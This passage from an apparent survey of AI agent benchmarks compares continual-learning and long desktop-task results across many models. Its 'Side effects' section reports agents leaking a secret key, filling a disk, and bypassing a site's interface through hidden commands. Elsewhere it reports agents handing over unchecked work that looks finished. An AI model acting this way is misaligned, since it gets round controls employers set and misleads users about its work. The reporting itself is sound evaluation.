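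The guidance came from a model that had seen the solutions, so Opus might not have found the same pointers alone. But the textbooks contained a lot that Opus could use once something directed it to the right page. An agent with a 500-page software manual has a similar problem finding the pages it needs.

### Old manuals and missing steps

The MAGE researchers tested what happens when the documentation is poor. They gave the planner different material for the Calc tasks, with the trained version of UI-TARS-1.5 doing the work:

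| What the planner received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Best five sections of the 2021 manual | 34.0% |
| Best five sections of the 2010 manual | 25.5% |
| Best five sections after removing a quarter of the 2021 manual | 25.5% |
| Best five after removing half | 21.3% |
| Best five after removing three-quarters | 17.0% |
| Five random sections of the 2021 manual | 27.7% |
| Sections ranked sixth to tenth | 14.9% |
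| No plan | 14.9% |

Old and incomplete manuals were worse than a full, recent one but better than no plan. Even the 2010 manual was useful, probably because basic spreadsheet operations change slowly.

Five pages chosen at random produced a higher score than the 2010 manual, although they are unlikely to explain how to do a particular task. The planner is almost four times the agent's size and must already know a lot about spreadsheets, so much of the benefit may come from its own knowledge and not from the manual. Running the planner with no manual would test this, but the researchers report that for only one task, which took the agent seven steps instead of five. Every score in the table except the first comes from a single run, and one task is worth two points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

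The planner would have less knowledge of an obscure program, so the manual would matter more. An outdated manual could then do harm, because the planner would have no other knowledge to correct it with.

A good manual doesn't guarantee a good plan, either. The researchers checked 47 of the Calc plans by hand and judged 34 procedurally correct. The planner sees only the first screenshot and never revises the plan. If a step is missing, or a dialog appears that the manual doesn't mention, the agent has to work out the rest from the screen.

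### Knowledge that comes only from use

Reading is least helpful with facts that the documentation leaves out, like the unit of `molview`'s distance limit. A similar problem arose in a *SkillsBench* task that required calculating an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model that wrote the skill file assumed the scan was in millimetres, marked this as critical and built the conversion into a script. In both runs that followed, the agent used the script without question and reported a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The skill file written by people warned against that assumption.

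The maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the assumption was less unreasonable than it first appeared. The agent could not have known that, but it could have checked whether the mass was plausible for an object of that size. This might have exposed a wrong unit even though neither the scan nor the instructions showed which unit was right.

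## Experiments on series of related tasks

An employer expects a new employee to do the tenth job better than the first. Most benchmarks can't measure whether an agent improves this way, because the harness clears everything between tasks. The chemist's agent could draw the hydrogen bonds in ten proteins and rediscover the selection rule each time, and its score would be an average of ten first attempts.

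Running an existing benchmark in order, with the agent's memory switched on, wouldn't solve the problem. In a talk in August 2026, Asawa, who leads Berkeley's Continual Learning Bench, explained that benchmark designers choose tasks that have little to do with one another. Solving the first problem in a mathematics competition, for example, hardly helps with the second.

### Six series with a hidden structure

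Continual Learning Bench, released in June 2026, has six series with 301 problems in total. The disguised Amazon database is one of them. Each series has its own hidden structure for the agent to discover:

| Series | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database | 40 questions | Table names, units and gaps in the data | Correct answers with few queries |
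| Bug fixes | 19 in two Python libraries | Where the relevant code is and how to test it | Working fixes in few steps |
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels have transmitters, including silent ones | An accurate map of occupied channels |
| Furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How fast each type of product grows in three cities | Accurate forecasts for five years |
| Disease studies | 20 sets of patient data | Which traits predict survival | Accurate estimates for 36 groups of patients |
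| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three opponents | Profit |

The radio series gives the cleanest measurement of learning. Each scan shows only the transmitters that are active at that moment, so an agent needs earlier scans to know about the silent ones. Without earlier scans, every system Asawa and colleagues tested averaged 0.22 out of 1. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.51 with its history in the context. With the same model, ACE, a memory system that maintains a written playbook of lessons, still averaged 0.22. Since all the systems had the same score without experience, the differences between them came from what they kept from earlier scans and how well they used it.

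The researchers compared twelve combinations of model and memory across all six series. In the table, "plain history" is the raw record kept in the context. Gain is normalised as a share of the possible improvement. Reward is scaled so that 0% is GPT-5.4's score without experience and 100% is the maximum.

| What the system kept | Model | Reward | Gain | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
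| Plain history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.3% | 25.4% | $30 |
| Plain history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| One long Claude Code session | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.0% | 23.9% | $39 |
| Extracted memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| Plain history | Claude Opus 4.7 | 10.2% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3 Flash | 8.0% | 16.4% | $8 |
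| One long Codex session | GPT-5.4 | 6.6% | 14.6% | $27 |
| Playbook (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Notepad | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −0.2% | 9.4% | $13 |
| Plain history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.6% | 6.2% | $15 |

Every system had a positive average gain, so these models, all from April 2026 or earlier, did learn from experience. But the best achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement.

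Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain history works better than dedicated memory systems. The evidence is good for ACE, which cost more than three times as much as plain history with the same model and gained less than half as much. It is weaker for Mem0, which matched plain history's gain at the same cost. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the notepad did slightly better than plain history. The margins of error are also wide, at about 9 points for GPT-5.4 with plain history. It is safer to conclude that elaborate memory gave no reliable advantage. Learn2Play Bench found something similar with raw records in games.

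Asawa tentatively suggests that a model may be too confident in what it has already written down, which makes its notes harder to revise when new information arrives. The extra processing can also fill the context with irrelevant material. He doesn't know whether plain history would still do so well over hundreds or thousands of tasks.

### Where experience helped and where it hurt

The averages don't show how much the results differed between series. In furniture sales and the database, all twelve systems did better with experience. Claude Code improved most in the database, from 8.2 to 22.1 points out of 40. But in poker, five of the twelve won less money with experience than without it, and in the disease studies, seven made worse estimates.

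The worst result was in poker, where Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (a unit of betting) when it played every hand afresh, but only 115 when it kept a notepad. With plain history, it won 340. The opponents change during the series, so notes about one player may have misled the model about the next.

Of the six, the bug fixes are the most like learning an unfamiliar program, and the gains on them were small. The largest was 3 points out of 19, and four systems did slightly worse with experience. The two Python libraries are public, so the models may have known them from training and had less to learn.

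One case from the furniture series shows how an agent can overreact to its latest result. After a forecast that scored 0.945, the agent decided that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York. It changed its forecast to about 230 a year for the next five years, with no growth. The next score was 0.936, and the agent decided that it had underestimated the same product. Its new forecast started at 321 and grew by 16% a year, reaching 580. The score covered 75 forecasts and had fallen by only 0.009, so it was very weak evidence about one bed frame. Someone with several years of records would have done better to fit a trend to all of them.

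An agent can also fail to use what it has kept. When one agent reached its fifteenth set of patient data, it had already seen studies that measured family history, education and other traits missing from the current study. It needed that evidence to estimate survival for 28 of the 36 groups, but it decided that those 28 belonged to another study and gave them all the same figures.

The margins of error leave out some of the noise in the gains, because the researchers ran each system without experience only once. In the furniture series, Sonnet 4.6 scored about 10 out of 12 with either plain history or a notepad. Its gain was 4.8 with plain history and 5.8 with the notepad, because its scores without experience were 5.2 and 4.3. Part of the difference between the two gains could be chance.

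The public leaderboard still listed only the original twelve systems in late November 2026, so it had no results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Some of its figures differ from the paper's. For example, Opus 4.7's reward is 18.3% on the leaderboard but 10.2% in the paper, and Mem0's gain with GPT-5.4 is now larger than plain history's (22.4% compared with 18.9%). The project has no human baseline yet but is working on one for some of the series.

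Some of the more recent evidence isn't public. The research organisation Epoch AI uses a card-based game as a benchmark, in which a model plays eight games to learn and then two that count. Epoch also runs the benchmark with part of the learning set-up removed and compares the results, but since September 2026 it has analysed that comparison internally instead of publishing it as interactive charts.

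### Ladders of work assignments

*Continual Learning Exam*, from October 2026, uses tasks that are much closer to a professional's job. More than 50 experts wrote 120 "ladders", each with five assignments for the same role. The ladders cover 89 roles in fields such as finance, healthcare and engineering. An agent must pass each assignment to reach the next, and to pass it must meet all of the assignment's criteria, about 27 on average.

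In one ladder, a team makes chips using an old version of Ibex, an open-source processor design. At level 1, the agent finds out which later bug fixes affect the team's chip. At level 2, it uses that list to explain why a counter gives wrong readings. At levels 3 to 5, it adapts the fixes to the old design, prepares the patched version for a security review, and writes a notice about faults in chips that customers have already bought. An engineer who had done the first four assignments would know the design well by the fifth.

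The researchers ran each agent through all 120 ladders twice, keeping its notes and skills from one ladder to the next. In one run, it could submit its work once per level. In the other, an agent that failed learned which broad category of criteria it had failed, but not the criteria themselves, and could revise its work and submit again. These are the results for six of the 17 agents:

| Agent | Levels passed, one submission | Levels passed, with feedback and a revision | Ladders finished, one submission | Ladders finished, with feedback and a revision |
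|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 42.2% | 47.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 27.0% | 40.2% | 6.7% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 27.8% | 33.2% | 11.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in Hermes-Agent | 25.3% | 33.7% | 8.3% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash in OpenClaw | 18.7% | 24.0% | 2.5% | 5.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max in Hermes-Agent | 25.7% | 26.7% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

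Feedback and a revision raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across all 17 models. Opus 5 did best but finished fewer than a quarter of the ladders. The trials didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any of the Fable models.

### Does the exam measure learning?

A second attempt would help even an agent with no memory, so the 5.3-point gain does not measure learning. An agent that never learns and has a 60% chance of passing any level on any attempt would pass 28% of the levels on average with one attempt per level, and 61% with two. The increase is this large because passing a level also gives the agent access to the levels above. Real agents gained far less, which suggests that they often failed the same level again despite the feedback. Opus 5 failed the first level of 25 ladders with one submission and of 17 with two.

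To measure what the agents learned from earlier ladders, the researchers would need a run that starts each ladder with nothing kept from the others. *Continual Learning Exam* describes such a run but reports no results from one. The scores therefore show how much professional work these agents can complete, but not how much their experience contributed.

Even that comparison would not measure learning within a ladder, where the agent's files from earlier levels remain available. In 88 of the 120 ladders, the instructions or marking criteria for a later level refer to an earlier level's files. A new engineer who took over the Ibex project at level 5 would also benefit from good patches and test results, without having learned anything from making them.

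The benchmark does allow a better test, because an agent can start partway up a ladder with the necessary files already prepared. Researchers could give the same files to an agent that had done the earlier levels and to one that hadn't, then compare their work on the next level to see whether the experience helped.

With feedback and a revision, the typical agent passed 55% of the second levels it reached and 80% of the fifth levels, even though fifth levels have more criteria. Experience and selection could both have raised the later pass rates. An agent reaches the fifth level only on ladders where it has already passed four times, and those are likely to be the ladders that suit it best. The researchers also point this out, and the data can't separate the two effects.

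The choice of harness clearly affected performance. Six models ran in both Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, two open agent harnesses, and all six did better in Hermes-Agent. Their average completion with feedback was 28.2% in Hermes-Agent and 16.8% in OpenClaw. Better memory could partly explain the difference, but Hermes-Agent also used almost twice as many tokens.

The grading also adds some uncertainty. An AI agent marks the work, and in a sample it agreed with human markers on 96.9% of individual criteria. That is high, but failing one criterion fails the whole level. If disagreements were independent, a level with 27 criteria would have a more than 50% chance of containing at least one. Disagreements probably cluster on a few difficult submissions, and many would not change the level's result, so the true effect on results is likely to be smaller.

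### Separating skill files from history

*ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with and without experience from earlier tasks. It used 100 tasks in each of five fields, ordered roughly from easy to hard so that skills from earlier tasks could help with later ones. After each task, the agent received feedback and could write or revise skill files. The same model also did every task separately, with nothing carried over from the others.

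These are the differences in average score, in points out of 100:

| Field | GPT-4o | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | +12.7 | +23.5 | +20.9 |
| Mathematics | +10.0 | +7.5 | −0.8 |
| Finance | +5.0 | +6.0 | +2.8 |
| Office work | +7.7 | +0.5 | +3.5 |
| Law | −0.6 | +4.4 | +3.9 |

Working through the tasks in sequence raised the score in 13 of the 15 cases. The average gain across all 15 was 7.1 points.

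The large improvement in healthcare may partly reflect learning how to present an answer. On healthcare questions that required an exact match with a short reference answer, GPT-5.3-Codex went from 32% to 86%. Feedback on a few dozen tasks seems unlikely to have taught the model that much medicine, and it probably learned what form the answers should take. Learning this is useful, as it is for a new employee, but it is shallower than working out how a program behaves.

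Guan and colleagues then separated the effect of the skill files from that of the history. In a third condition, the agent kept the record of earlier tasks and feedback but couldn't write skill files. They ran this condition with the two newer models in law, finance and healthcare. On tasks with valid outputs in every condition, the average scores were 46.9 for independent tasks, 58.5 with history alone and 58.2 with history and skill files, so the skill files added nothing on average.

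The skill files affected which kinds of task the agents did well. On questions with one exact answer, agents with skill files did better than agents with history alone in five of the six combinations of model and field, and tied in the other. On open-ended tasks, the agents with history alone did better in five of the six. A written procedure may help an agent give a precise answer but make it too rigid when the task calls for judgement.

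The number of skill files was a poor measure of how much an agent had learned. GPT-4o, by far the oldest of the three models, wrote more files than GPT-5.3-Codex but used them less often. It tended to write a narrow file for each task instead of combining related lessons into a general one.

### Experience from unrelated tasks

These series give agents an advantage that a real job may not. Guan and colleagues chose and ordered their tasks so that skills would recur, and about 70% of the eligible tasks needed at least one main skill that had come up before. An office agent might instead have to draft a contract, then clean up a spreadsheet, then fix a website.

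*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested how much it matters whether earlier work can be reused. The researchers built series of coding, research and language tasks. They designed some so that earlier solutions, evidence or methods would be reusable, and others without ensuring this. Differences between memory designs were clear when earlier work was reusable. In the other series, and on tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made the agent worse.

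An agent that keeps everything may perform worse if most of its past work is irrelevant to the current task. It may retrieve the wrong note and apply a rule about contracts to a spreadsheet, which a human employee would rarely do. The gains in Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench are therefore probably larger than the same systems would achieve in a job with little repetition.

### Twelve hours on one task

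An agent can also gain experience by working on one difficult task for a long time. ByteDance's Seed research team studied this in *EdgeBench* (July 2026). Its 134 tasks include scientific analysis, software engineering, mathematical proofs and games. Agents had 12 hours for each task. Human experts put an average of 57 hours into each one.

Agents got feedback in two ways. They could run their own tests as often as they liked, and they could submit work to a separate judge, which scored it against hidden criteria. The researchers recorded the best score so far at each point, with three runs per model on each task:

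| Model | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 49.8 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 42.1 | 46.3 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 34.0 | 38.0 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 31.0 |

Averaged over all the tasks, each model's score followed a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half of that ceiling, and β determines how steep the curve is. Opus 4.8 gained 6.7 points from two hours to four, but only 4.1 from four to eight. A curve fitted to the first six and a half hours predicted the scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about a point.

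The researchers call this a scaling law of learning from real environments, but it describes only the average. On individual tasks, scores stalled for hours and then jumped. Other S-shaped curves fit almost as well, so the data give little support to the researchers' theory for this particular one. More importantly, the curve tracks the best score so far, which can never go down, so an agent that tried random solutions for 12 hours would also produce a rising curve.

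To test whether the gain came only from having more chances to succeed, one experiment gave Opus 4.8 the same 12 hours on 17 tasks in two ways. It either worked continuously or made six separate two-hour attempts, with nothing carried over between them and only the best result counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 and the separate attempts 36.1, so extra chances don't explain the whole gain.

Learning may not account for all of the remaining 6.9 points, because the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its experience. After two hours of writing a program, it could continue from where it had stopped, while the other agent had to start again from an empty folder. A fairer comparison would give a fresh agent the files but not the history.

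The research team also compared two versions of Opus 4.8, one with a context of 200,000 tokens and one with a million, on 42 tasks. Both could keep files and notes. The longer-context version was 5.8 points ahead after two hours and 4.4 points ahead after 12. This fits the results from the other benchmarks, where agents did well by keeping more of the original record.

One run shows how an agent can use feedback over a long period. GPT-5.5 had to reconstruct a published analysis of gravitational waves from the raw detector data. It made 224 submissions, only 27 of which noticeably improved its best score. Partway through, the scores for each part of the task showed that its estimates of how the two black holes moved were the weakest. It concentrated on these estimates for about an hour, and their score rose from 64 to 89. It then left them unchanged and worked on the remaining errors. Its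 overall score rose from 42.8 to 67.0.

### Are newer models learning faster?

*EdgeBench* also reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. The researchers chose 18 tasks on which models made similarly poor first attempts, averaging about 7 points out of 100, and measured how much each model improved in two hours. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Newer models didn't always submit more often, but more of their submissions led to a better score.

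Starting from similar scores removes only some of the advantage of prior knowledge, because a good programmer can improve a bad first draft faster than a weak programmer can, even if neither learns anything about the problem. The trend is good evidence that newer agents make better use of two hours, but it is less clear how much of that improvement comes from faster learning. The study ended before GPT-6 Astra came out.

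### Comparing the designs

The main comparison in each study changes something different:

| Study | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Continual Learning Bench | Model, memory system and problems | Whether the system has any earlier experience |
| ContinualSkillBench | Model and tasks | History and feedback, and in a further run the skill files |
| EdgeBench's restart test | Model, tasks and total time | Experience and unfinished work together |
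| Continual Learning Exam | Model, harness and ladders | Feedback and a second submission together |

Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench best isolate the effect of experience. EdgeBench comes fairly close, while the exam's published results don't isolate it at all. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) breaks this effect down further on a series of machine-learning research tasks, separately measuring how earlier experience changes an agent's starting point, what it explores and its final result. These measurements could distinguish an agent that only starts with a better draft from one that also searches more intelligently.

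All three studies that removed agents' experience found that the agents did better with it on average. Their gains can't be compared directly because the scales differ. Continual Learning Bench and ContinualSkillBench also found that the benefit depends heavily on the kind of work, and that condensing experience has no consistent advantage over keeping the record.

None of these studies tested agents that work mainly by looking at a screen and clicking. Agents in Continual Learning Bench wrote queries, commands and reports, and those in the exam used its 19 simulated applications through programming interfaces. *EdgeBench* left out tasks that depend on operating a graphical interface, because a low score might reflect poor visual perception instead of poor learning. A full record that included screenshots would also outgrow the context much sooner.

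## Benchmarks of long computer tasks and repeated runs

Tests of agents that work through a screen measure whether the agent finishes the job, and rarely whether it learns. Since June 2026, they have included some jobs that take a person several hours. The results are mainly evidence for or against the reliability claim, that someone can leave an agent to work alone.

### Short desktop tasks

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released the OSWorld test in April 2024. A typical task is to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, and an automatic check then inspects the result. *OSWorld* reported that people could complete about 72% of the tasks and the best model 12%. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of about ten people spent two months fixing some 300 reported problems before the lab relaunched the test as OSWorld-Verified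 in July 2025.

Scores have risen quickly since then. These are results for Anthropic's models working from screenshots, taken from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results:

| Model | Date of result | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 43.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | October 2025 | 62.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March 2026 | 72.1% |
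| Claude Fable 5 | August 2026 | 86.0% |

Fable 5 scores well above humans, but the human score comes from the original study, before the lab repaired the tasks. People might do better on the repaired version. The tasks are also short, taking a person a median of about two minutes, and most involve one or two well-known programs such as LibreOffice or Chrome.

A high score on short tasks is weak evidence that an agent can do long ones, because the chances of error compound. Suppose a job consists of 48 two-minute pieces, errors are independent, and the agent never corrects them. The agent would need to get each piece right 99.8% of the time to finish the job nine times out of ten.

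### Workflows that take an hour or more

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a harder test of 108 workflows in fields such as research, finance and video production. The median workflow would take a skilled person about 1.6 hours, according to estimates by two annotators per task. Agents usually get 500 steps.

Each task is scored on an average of about 27 checkpoints. Binary completion is the share of tasks in which the agent meets every checkpoint, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints it meets. Software tests most checkpoints by inspecting the final state of files and accounts. An AI judge grades the rest, which make up about 12% of the total score.

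The benchmark also partly tests the operation claim. Its 31 websites run on the researchers' own servers, and most imitate real services under new names. For example, MailHub resembles Gmail, and ExpenseFlow resembles Oracle's expense system. A model released before the benchmark is unlikely to have been trained on these exact sites, though its training would have included similar ones. The researchers found that inability to operate the controls was rarely the reason agents failed.

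### An expense claim in 493 steps

In one task, the user has attended the NeurIPS conference and given a talk at Stanford, and now wants to claim the costs. The receipts are in MailHub, the card payments are in a bank account, and some other documents are on the desktop. The university's guide to travel claims is already open, and the user asks the agent to follow it. *OSWORLD 2.0* includes a record of one agent's run.

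The agent starts by reading the guide to find the account code for each type of expense, such as 10120 for conference airfares, because it can't guess these codes. From step 10 it goes through the inbox, which has messages from the conference, an airline, Stanford and Airbnb. One Airbnb receipt lists four nights at $461.50, a service fee of $260.61 and taxes of $247.38, and the agent has to claim the total of $2,353.99.

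The form also asks for an employee number and a cost centre. The emails contain neither, and the user has only mentioned that an earlier report contains "my personal particulars". At step 139 the agent opens that report in ExpenseFlow and finds both. At step 249 it filters the bank transactions by travel and compares four payments with the receipts.

At step 274 the agent writes a short program that assembles the evidence into three documents. It then fills in the claim with five lines of expenses, attaches the documents, chooses an approver and submits it at step 492. The partial score is 76%, but the task counts as a failure under binary completion because the agent entered a wrong location for the daily allowance and left some images out of the attachments.

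The agent learned a fair amount within the task. It applied rules from a guide in a different program hundreds of steps later, although a finance department would probably have sent back the claim it produced.

While working, the agent may also receive a new email that requires it to revise the claim, or it may have to ask the user about an inconsistency in the evidence. The record of this run covers neither event, but other tasks show what agents do in these situations.

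### Results from June to December 2026

The first results came from models available in June 2026. The last column here is the cost per task divided by the completion rate:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score | Cost per task | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
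| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | $269 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

Opus 4.8 cost $72 a task, about as much as 1.6 hours of work at $45 an hour, and left four out of five tasks unfinished. MiniMax M3 cost little to run per completed task, but an employer would have to work out which one of its 22 attempts succeeded. Checking the other 21 would probably cost much more than running them.

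Six months later the best completion rate had more than doubled. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*, a leaderboard from a data company that helped to develop the benchmark, showed these scores on 5 December 2026:

| Model | Binary completion | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 39.3% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 26.9% | 62.0% |

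Opus 5 also got further on the tasks it failed, meeting about 60% of their checkpoints on average, while Opus 4.8 met about 43% in the tasks it failed. These averages are derived from the overall partial scores, in which a completed task counts as 100%.

The 44.3% is less certain than it looks. The board lists a second Opus 5 entry with the same effort and tools at 31.4%, without explaining the difference. The exact figure, 44.33%, also doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108. It matches 43 out of 97, so the score may leave out 11 tasks. If Opus 5 had failed all 11, its completion rate would be 39.8%.

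Snorkel's board has no entry for Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models at the time. Steel.dev's list of companies' published scores also omits them but includes their predecessors. Anthropic reported 41.7% binary completion and a 77.9% partial score for Fable 5.1, but on modified tasks with modified grading. OpenAI reported a 72.6% partial score for GPT-6 Astra on the subset of tasks that work without internet access. These results are roughly level with the best Opus 5 entry, but the conditions differ too much to rank the three models.

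The choice of measure also affects how good agents look. Epoch AI charts binary completion, while Steel.dev ranks models by partial score because it distinguishes between them better. Partial scores are useful for tracking progress, but 44% is the more relevant figure for someone deciding whether to delegate a claim like the one above. Someone willing to correct a nearly finished claim could still save time.

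### Length, steps and time

Among the June models, completion fell sharply as tasks got longer:

| Estimated time for a person | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 24.0% | 20.0% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 4.8% | 5.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% |

Each group has only 17 to 25 tasks, so a single task changes a group's score by 4 to 6 percentage points. The drop after 137 minutes is still large enough to take seriously. Opus 5 may have a different limit, but nobody has published the same breakdown for it.

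The models also scored low on the shortest tasks, where length can't be the main reason. Of the tasks that would take a person less than half an hour, only 11% were easy for the five models in the analysis, and 44% were hard. In one of these, the agent has to book a hotel room on a site where a moving advertisement covers the page. A person can close the advertisement easily, but the agent locates the close button from a still image, and the button has moved by the time it clicks.

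Raising the step limit helped Opus 4.7 but not GPT-5.5. Taking one action at a time, Opus 4.7 completed 4.6% of the tasks with a limit of 150 steps, 13.0% with 300 and 13.9% with 500. GPT-5.5 completed 13% with all three limits. It used up its steps in only one of its 108 runs, so it nearly always ended the run itself. The agents using scientific programs usually failed by running out of steps or time before they delivered anything. GPT-5.5's failures here are more dangerous for a user because it hands over work that looks finished.

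Speed has improved more clearly. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scores seven points higher. Forty minutes is less than half the median estimated time for a person on the full benchmark. This comparison overstates Astra's speed advantage, because the human estimates are for finishing the task and Astra often doesn't finish.

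### How the runs went wrong

The researchers read runs by the June models to see why the models failed. The agents often lost track of explicit requirements, such as a file format or naming rule. They had read the requirement early on, but after hundreds of steps it remained only in a compressed summary of their reasoning, or not at all.

The agents also missed new information. In one task, an accountant asks the agent to fill in a purchase-order form using rules a manager has posted in a team chat. While the agent is reading the requests, the manager allows an exception for a marketing camera. A later message raises the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changes the approved supplier. Opus 4.7 kept the form in order but missed a late approval for one item. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file instead of using the program, and overwrote a row it should have left alone.

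When information was missing, agents tended to guess or carry on without it. In one visa application task, the student's bank certificate showed $12,000 but the programme cost $18,000. Weaker agents submitted the application anyway. In a better run, the agent stopped at step 283, explained the shortfall and asked for a new certificate. When the new certificate arrived, the agent noticed that the file was in a hidden folder and had the same account number and deposit date as the old one, and told the user before continuing.

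Finally, agents checked too little. Less than 7% of each model's activity went to recovering from errors and repairing them. An analysis by GPT-5.5, which people then verified, found that GPT-5.5 had stopped too early or without enough checking in 90 of its 108 runs, and Opus 4.7 in 86. In the expense claim, for example, the agent compared the payments with the receipts but submitted without catching the wrong location or the missing images.

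The researchers conclude that agents are weakest when they have to find information they weren't given directly or keep it up to date. The case studies support this better than the scores do. Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 50.4% on tasks with hidden information and 49.1% overall. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each completed three of the ten tasks in which messages arrive midway, well above their usual rate. Ten tasks are too few to show that agents handle such messages well, but the scores don't suggest that the messages are the main obstacle.

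Some models seem to have had trouble with tutorials. On the 22 tasks that require following a guide, a video or an earlier piece of work, GPT-5.5's partial score was 37.5%, 12 points below its average. Opus 4.7 scored 6 points below its average, and Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above its own. Videos were particularly hard because the agents extracted still frames and lost the timing. An agent could see that a title moved across the screen but not how fast. This limits what agents can learn from the many tutorials that exist only as videos.

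These observations are about models from the first half of 2026. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra asks questions when the answer could change the outcome, and takes in new requirements without losing track of the original task. Those are the right improvements, but OpenAI has not reported separate measurements of them. The partial score of 72.6% shows an improvement without identifying what improved.

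### Side effects

Because an agent can complete its task and still do damage, *OSWORLD 2.0* has eight safety checks that don't affect the score, for problems such as exposed passwords, corrupted documents and weakened security settings. In one task, the agent had to finish a machine-learning project and publish the code. Sonnet 4.6 saw a secret access key in one of the files, treated it as an ordinary part of the program, and published it with everything else. It got full marks for the task but failed the safety check.

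In another run, an agent noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of disk space left, then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio and filled the disk.

The researchers also looked for agents that went round the normal interface, in 108 runs each by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Read hidden data from a browser or application | 16 runs | 14 runs |
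| Bypassed the visible interface | 27 runs | 45 runs |
| of which forced a program to close | 11 runs | 12 runs |

On the hotel site, GPT-5.5 gave up on the advertisement and the buttons and searched the site's code. It found internal commands that users never see, and used one to open the checkout page directly. The booking was what the user wanted, and the run got full marks. But a site may use its buttons to enforce a rule, such as a spending limit, and an agent that bypasses them may break that rule.

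Some shortcuts are safe. Most of Opus 4.7's cases were changes to the computer's settings or environment, and some of these may have been harmless. In the statistics tasks, using R instead of an unfamiliar package was often sensible. But the resourcefulness that helps an agent get past a broken button also helps it get past a control that someone put there on purpose, which is a problem for employers.

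Newer models appear to be more careful. In OpenAI's own test, which used computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved in 2.4% of cases, Fable 5.1 in 9.5%, Opus 5 in 11.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 22.0%. Adding a second system that reviews actions before they happen reduced Sol's rate to 4.3% and Astra's to 1.8%. OpenAI hasn't published the tasks, so the figures are better evidence that its own models have improved than of how companies compare.

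### Agents' Last Exam

Agents' Last Exam, released in 2026, also uses long professional tasks with results that a computer can verify. Agents can choose among the screen, a command line, code and direct connections to other services. Graphical software is the main tool in only 34% of the public tasks, so passing depends more on completing professional work than on operating unfamiliar programs.

On version 1.1, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra first with 47.5%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 46.9% and Qwen 4 with 46.7%. These scores are too close for the order to mean much. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% in OpenAI's launch table, but OpenAI doesn't say which version of the exam it used, so it is unclear whether GPT-6.2 Astra does better or worse than GPT-6 Astra.

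So the best agents complete just under half the tasks on both this exam and OSWorld 2.0. The similarity is partly a coincidence, since each test's designers chose how hard to make it. On MBABench 2.0, in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets, the top score on Snorkel's site is 15.8%, from Astra in Codex. Astra in ChatGPT scores half that, 7.9%, so the choice of product can matter as much as the choice of model.

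### The chance of succeeding every time

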